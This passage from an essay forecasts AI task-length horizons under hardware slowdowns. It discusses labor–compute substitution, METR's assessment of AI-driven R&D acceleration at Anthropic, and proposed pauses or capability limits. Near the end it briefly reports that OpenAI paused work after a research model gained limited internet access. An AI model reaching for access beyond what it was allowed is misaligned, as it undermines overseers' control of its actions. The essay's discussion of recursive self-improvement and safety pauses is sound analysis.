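With slower hardware growth, AI completes month-long tasks with 50 percent reliability in 2033, instead of 2029 on the old trend. At 80 percent reliability, the same milestone is delayed by seven years. This delay is longer because models reach 80 percent reliability later, so more of the wait falls in the period of slow growth. Week-long tasks at 50 percent reliability come earlier and are delayed by only two years.

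These delays grow if larger models bring diminishing returns, which the dip at the top of the Llama and Qwen lines might suggest. If *s* falls as compute rises, the projected delay to the week-long horizon is seven years instead of two.

### What the latest measurements change

The horizon has grown much faster than the model assumed. By April 2026 the best models completed tasks of roughly 17 hours, and the horizon had been doubling every 129 days since 2023, according to the website Globaia, which uses METR's data. That is about sevenfold growth a year, compared with 3.3-fold if the horizon doubled every seven months.

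METR considers time-horizon measurements above 16 hours unreliable because it has too few tasks that long. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* therefore quotes METR's estimate that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, has a horizon of "at least" 16 hours. By November, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) was reporting that abilities relevant to AI research had also become harder to measure.

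If a month of work is 167 hours, a model's 17-hour horizon must double 3.3 times to reach month-long tasks. The dates below show when that would happen, starting from April 2026.

| Doubling time | AI completes month-long tasks half the time |
|---|---|
| 129 days | June 2027 |
| 7 months | March 2028 |
| 14 months | February 2030 |

Even if progress had slowed in April 2026 to doubling every fourteen months, the milestone would come three years before the model's date of 2033. AI is now well past the forecast's starting point.

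The equations are harder to judge. If horizon growth is proportional to compute growth, and the two grew equally fast before, compute should have been growing about sevenfold a year, but OpenAI's grew about fourfold. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum essay, also finds that horizon growth sped up in 2024 and 2025 without faster growth in compute costs. Its author considers whether this was a one-time gain from training models to reason before they answer. Two years of doubling every 3.5 months instead of every seven would make horizons about ten times as long as on the old trend, putting them about two years ahead of it. If the gain cannot recur, all the model's dates should move earlier, but a hardware slowdown would still lengthen the remaining wait as the equations predict.

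### Whether research labor can replace hardware

The model treats experiment compute as the only input to better algorithms, so adding researchers or making them faster would not speed up algorithmic progress. The paper acknowledges that this rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems improve AI faster and faster on a fixed stock of chips.

Another version of the model includes human researchers and gives labor two thirds of the weight in algorithmic progress and compute one third. Halving compute growth then slows the horizon's growth by 45 percent instead of 50. The change is small because OpenAI's staff grows only about 1.6-fold a year, but AI labor can grow much faster. In this version, if compute growth fell from fourfold to twofold a year, progress would continue at its old pace as long as effective research labor grew 6.7-fold a year.

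That calculation assumes labor can always substitute for compute to some degree. The objection is that researchers have to test their ideas, so if they have plenty of ideas but few chips, more ideas are worth little. Tom Davidson discusses this objection in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), but does not consider it decisive.

Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, a number that measures how easily one input replaces another. In a common formula with equal weights for the two inputs,

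research output = (½ × compute^ρ + ½ × labor^ρ)^(1/ρ)

and the elasticity is 1 ÷ (1 − ρ). The table shows what happens when labor grows and compute stays fixed.

| Elasticity | Output with 100 times the labor | Output with unlimited labor |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.98 times | 2 times |
| 1 | 10 times | no limit |
| 2 | 30 times | no limit |

If the elasticity of substitution between labor and compute is below 1, even infinitely many AI researchers would speed up research only by a fixed factor. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate this elasticity from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. In their basic model, labor and compute replace each other easily. When they assumed that a useful experiment needs more compute as the leading models grow, the two became complements, with an elasticity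 below 1. With only four companies and ten years of patchy data, they could not settle which model is right.

Even when labor can replace compute, faster progress may not sustain itself. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* calls acceleration self-sustaining if the growth rate of *A* rises as *A* rises, with outside inputs held fixed. Suppose AI does all the research, hardware stays fixed, and the number of AI researchers rises in proportion to *A*, since more efficient models need fewer chips each. If labor has a weight of α, the growth rate then rises with *A* only if

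α × (λ/β) > 1

With the estimates for OpenAI, the left side is 0.67 × 0.95 = 0.64, so each gain would come more slowly than the last. This calculation leaves out improvements in the researchers. If better AI also produces better ideas, or brings in money for more chips, the feedback is stronger.

### What METR found at Anthropic

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that in 2026 METR researchers spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They tentatively estimated that AI assistance caused about 80 percent of the acceleration, and they were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it.

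Globaia describes the main public evidence, a combined score on many benchmarks. Anthropic's models, including unreleased ones, gained about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 points a year afterward, or 1.9 times the earlier pace (interval 1.5 to 2.8). Including other companies' models lowers the acceleration to 1.4 times.

Outsiders cannot check much of the rest. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers.

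Some observers had earlier attributed the improvement to hardware. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, a podcast episode recorded in July, Wiblin noted rumors that Claude Mythos Preview was about five times as large as its predecessors. Progress then seemed to return to its old rate, consistent with a single large training run having caused the jump. That explanation has since become less plausible. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that the newer internal models no longer fit the pattern of a one-time jump. He also notes that AI risk researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

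Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that if AI doubled the pace of overall progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than a factor of two. Part of that progress comes from larger training runs, which AI assistance has not sped up, so algorithms must be improving two to three times as fast as before. If labor and experiment compute matter equally, labor must have sped up by the square of that, or four to nine times. New ideas also get harder to find at the faster pace, which raises her estimate to about ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report a speedup of about twelve times.

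Cotra's estimate assumes that experiment compute kept growing at its earlier rate. METR ruled out faster growth in *training* compute, which is a much smaller quantity. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to give them more chips as well. He uses a formula from Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ labor^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45

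If AI multiplies labor and Anthropic multiplies experiment compute by the same factor, labor accounts for 55 percent of the combined gain. AI's share of the acceleration then falls from 80 percent to about 44 percent. To make software progress three times as fast, labor would have to rise 7.4-fold with no extra compute, but only 4.2-fold with twice as much experiment compute.

Tadepalli infers what Anthropic did from what it had reason to do, without a record to confirm it. The company's spending on compute did grow fourfold in the year to mid-2026, but that includes chips for serving customers. Either way, the assessment is evidence against a model that leaves out researchers, because even 44 percent of the acceleration is far more than zero.

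AI has not taken over the research, however. According to Globaia, Anthropic divided the work of building its models into 378 kinds of task and found that in August 2026 Claude led 26 percent of the work and fully automated none of it. In October, Epoch AI still answered "Not yet" to the question of whether AI can automate AI research.

### How much the labor assumption matters

The next table applies these views to a severe slowdown, in which compute growth falls from fourfold a year (OpenAI's recent rate) to 1.4-fold (roughly what cheaper chips alone would provide). The horizon doubles every seven months before the slowdown, so a tenfold increase would take 1.9 years if that pace continued.

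| What drives better algorithms | Pace after the slowdown | Time to a tenfold longer horizon |
|---|---|---|
| experiment compute only | 24% of the old pace | 8.0 years |
| compute, and staff growing 1.6-fold a year | 35% | 5.5 years |
| nothing that slows down (a steady threefold a year) | 58% | 3.4 years |
| compute, and AI and human labor growing tenfold a year | 90% | 2.2 years |

The last row is not a forecast based on METR's findings. It requires another tenfold gain every year, whereas a company whose researchers work ten times as fast has made that gain only once. METR saw no clear bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data for the next twelve months, but most of the expected hardware limits come later than that.

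### The case for a slowdown after 2028

The 1.4-fold rate comes from Vladimir Nesov's 2025 LessWrong essay, *Slowdown After 2028*. He compared the machine that trained GPT-4 in 2022, with about 24,000 A100s, to the one OpenAI was building in Abilene, Texas, for 2026, with 400,000 to 500,000 Blackwell chips. The newer machine is about 160 times as fast, which works out to 3.55-fold growth a year. The cost of a leading training system had been rising 2.35-fold a year. At that pace, one would cost $140 billion in 2028, which Nesov thought barely possible. By 2030 it would cost $770 billion, which he thought nobody would pay unless AI had become a transformative commercial success.

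Once spending stops rising, training systems can grow only as fast as price-performance improves. They would grow about 2,000-fold between 2022 and 2028, but the next 2,000-fold increase would take 22 years, until about 2050.

Nesov expected training text to run out at about the same time. Many leading models activate only a small part of their parameters for each token, which saves compute but requires more data. He estimates that a model that activates one parameter in 32 needs about 240 tokens per active parameter, instead of the usual 20. A training run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP would then need 1,400 trillion tokens, nearly three times the text on the indexed web.

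Commenters on the essay thought 1.4-fold was too low. One estimated that chip production would still grow 1.3-fold a year and chip performance 1.2-fold, or 1.56-fold together. Chip makers could also cut their profit margins, though Nesov calculated that this would save less than three of the 22 years.

In the essay, Nesov doubted that training models to reason would create new abilities, but Genewein and colleagues list results from 2026 that make this doubt hard to sustain, including a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture in quantum computing. Developers have also used less of their hardware for single training runs than he expected. He thought the Abilene machine could train a model with 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 2026, about four times what GPT-6 Astra used. His argument about money has held up better because it depends only on how fast costs rise and how much investors can pay.

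### Whether a forecast date falls before or after the limits

Many current forecasts give dates before Nesov's slowdown would begin. According to Globaia, in November 2026 all six forecasters at the AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, expected a superhuman AI researcher during 2027. This means an AI that can do all of an AI company's coding and matches the judgment of its best researchers. They also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI would match or beat top human experts at almost every cognitive task before 2028. Their forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows down.

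These dates change a lot from one forecast to the next. Less than a year earlier, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) had put full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model. The November forecast is mainly a response to METR's assessment, and it depends on whether Anthropic's pace has doubled once or will keep rising. If the pace stays doubled, 2027 would bring two years' worth of progress. Under the group's model, in which each gain speeds up the next, it would bring four to five. If the true speedup is only 1.2 to 1.5 times, Globaia puts superintelligence at about 2030.

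Other forecasts are later. In July, Wiblin thought fully automated AI research was plausible in 2028 but also saw a real chance that it would take until the mid-2030s, because AI still did badly at messy work such as running a shop. In METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa describes a simple model from February 2026 that predicts 99 percent automation of AI research in about 2032.

A forecaster can adjust any trend-based date for a hardware slowdown. If the old trend gives date *T*, progress slows at date *L*, and it then continues at a fraction *r* of the old pace,

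new date = *L* + (*T* − *L*) ÷ *r*

If *T* comes before *L*, the date stays the same. Choosing *L* takes some care because several limits could slow hardware at different times: electricity from 2028, spending from about 2031 and wafer supply from about 2032. AI progress would slow later than the hardware, because researchers would still have untested ideas and could learn to use their existing chips better. One commenter on Nesov's essay guessed that if developers stopped adding both chips and staff, algorithmic progress would take two or three years to fall to half its pace.

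The table starts from a 17-hour horizon in April 2026 and uses a doubling time of seven months. It sets *r* to 0.35, the figure for compute and a slowly growing staff, and counts a year of work as 2,000 hours.

| Length of task | No slowdown | Progress slows in 2029 | Progress slows in 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month | early 2028 | early 2028 | early 2028 |
| One year | spring 2030 | autumn 2032 | spring 2030 |
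| Ten years | early 2032 | early 2038 | mid-2034 |

If the horizon keeps doubling every 129 days, as it has recently, AI would reach the one-year horizon in September 2028 and the ten-year horizon in late 2029. A slowdown in 2029 would then delay only the ten-year horizon, to mid-2031. Disagreement about hardware limits therefore matters a great deal to people who expect AI to automate research in the 2030s, but little to those who expect it by 2028.

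This adjustment suits forecasts that simply extend a trend. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker's date of 2033 already accounts for a slowdown, so applying the adjustment to it would count the same delay twice.

### Deliberate limits

Developers or governments could also slow AI on purpose. Wiblin reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis all want to be able to coordinate a pause if necessary. More than 1,350 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement calling for tools to manage the speed of development. The AI Futures Project's forecasters go further and say it is urgent to pause or substantially slow the most advanced work.

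OpenAI has already paused some of its work twice for safety reasons, but both pauses were much too short to change a forecast. In August 2026 it announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, Axios reported. It also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited internet access, according to *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). Even if all progress had stopped for the eleven days of the second pause, the time horizon would have ended up about 6 percent shorter at the 129-day doubling time.

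On November 30, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed a more lasting arrangement in which developers would agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and would raise each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested gauging ability by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text.

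Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures on the measure and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to manipulate. He also expected such a limit to push developers toward more reinforcement learning. That seems likely, since reinforcement learning can improve a model's performance on long tasks without improving its text prediction.

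A limit on hardware would be easier to measure, but its effect depends on which hardware it covers. In Whitfill, Snodin and Becker's model, if a rule froze the size of training runs while experiment compute kept growing as before, the horizon would still grow at about half its old rate (0.95 ÷ 1.95, or 49 percent), because algorithms would keep improving. In a separate analysis, Tadepalli concludes that regulators should restrict all compute used for research and development.

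A pause in training would probably delay AI by less than the length of the pause if companies kept buying chips. If the world's stock of chips grew 2.5-fold during a year-long pause, developers would restart with that much more hardware and could quickly make up part of the lost time. If only one company paused, its rivals would carry on, and Chinese developers are only a few months behind.
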